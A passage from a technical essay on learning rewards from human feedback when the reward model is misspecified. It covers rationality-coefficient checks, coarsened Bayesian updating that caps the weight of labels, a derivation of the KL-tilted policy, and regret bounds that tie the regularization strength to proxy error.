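Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such failures by having the robot infer κ together with the reward. Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm down to keep a cup near the table, but none of the candidate rewards includes distance from the table. The push is unlikely under every candidate, so the inferred κ falls and the robot's beliefs about the reward stay spread out. *Feature Expansive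 Reward Learning* (2020) also uses a low κ as a signal to learn the missing feature, much as Grünwald and van Ommen treat a low η as a warning about the model.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this check can fail when a wrong candidate explains a person's input fairly well, because the robot then treats a missing feature as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the set of candidates gets more flexible. Large reward models are very flexible, so a high κ is weak evidence that they have learned the right reward.

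### A Bayesian reason for a cap

Coarsening is the closest Bayesian justification for limiting the weight of a proxy, because it caps the weight of the data at that of α observations, however many are collected. Suppose annotators favour the longer reply in 55% of 10,000 comparisons, and the two hypotheses are that readers favour longer replies 55% of the time or shorter ones 55% of the time. Standard Bayes gives odds of about 10⁸⁷ to 1 for the first hypothesis. If annotator bias could have shifted the observed figure by five percentage points, Miller and Dunson's formula gives α = 200, and the odds fall to about 51 to 1. More labels from the same annotators would barely raise these odds.

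This caps the weight of the labels in a belief about the reward, but it doesn't cap λ. We can derive a tilted policy in a similar way, though. Suppose that exactly one output is the intended one, and that the reference policy gives each output's prior probability of being it. Suppose also that the intended output's proxy reward falls short of the maximum by less than R. If R is unknown and has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, an output with shortfall s satisfies this bound with probability exp(−λs). Conditioning the prior on the bound gives exactly the tilted policy. On this reading, 1/λ is how large a shortfall we should tolerate on average, so a less trusted proxy gets a smaller λ.

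The derivation has two weak points. First, it treats the tilted policy as a belief about which output is intended, and someone with that belief has no reason to choose at random. At λ = 0.5, they would do best by always writing the adequate reply, which has probability 0.71 among the three. Second, it assumes that the intended output scores near the top and allows for no other kind of error, so it doesn't cover the reply with invented references, which has no shortfall. Miller and Dunson's distance has a related limitation, because it averages over the data and can be tiny when a model is badly wrong about something rare.

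### Regret when the reward class is wrong

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* gives the most direct theoretical link between λ and a wrong reward model. In each of T rounds, a learner sees a context, draws an action from a tilted policy and observes the true reward plus noise. It fits a reward from a fixed set of functions. The best function in that set is wrong by at most ζ for any context and action. Regret is the total shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty, compared with the tilted policy for the true reward at the same λ. With high probability, it is at most of order

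λ × ( d log(NT/δ) + Tζ² )

where N is the number of functions, d measures how hard they are to tell apart, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term grows slowly, so the average loss per round approaches something of order λζ², which more data can't remove. For tasks with H steps, the corresponding term is λH³Tζ², up to logarithmic factors.

The same term appears for a fixed proxy with errors of at most ζ. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, the proxy's tilted policy loses at most λζ²/2 compared with the tilted policy for the true reward. Halving λ halves this bound, but that does not by itself support softening, because the benchmark also changes with λ. At λ = 0 the benchmark is the reference policy, which anyone can match without a reward.

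We can use a fixed benchmark instead, such as always producing the best output. If the best outputs have reference probability Q, the true reward of the tilted policy falls short of that benchmark by at most

(1/λ) log(1/Q) + λζ²/2

This bound is smallest at λ = √(2 log(1/Q))/ζ, where it equals ζ√(2 log(1/Q)), so a larger error calls for a smaller λ. Always choosing the highest proxy reward loses at most 2ζ. Softening therefore has the better guarantee only if Q is above e⁻², or about 14%, and good answers to hard questions are usually much rarer than that.

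Both guarantees use the worst error on any output, so they help little when a proxy is badly wrong about something rare. In the three-reply example, lowering every proxy reward by 4 makes the largest error 4. The best reply has Q = 0.09, so the bounds are 8.8 with the best λ and 8 without softening, although no policy can lose more than 5.
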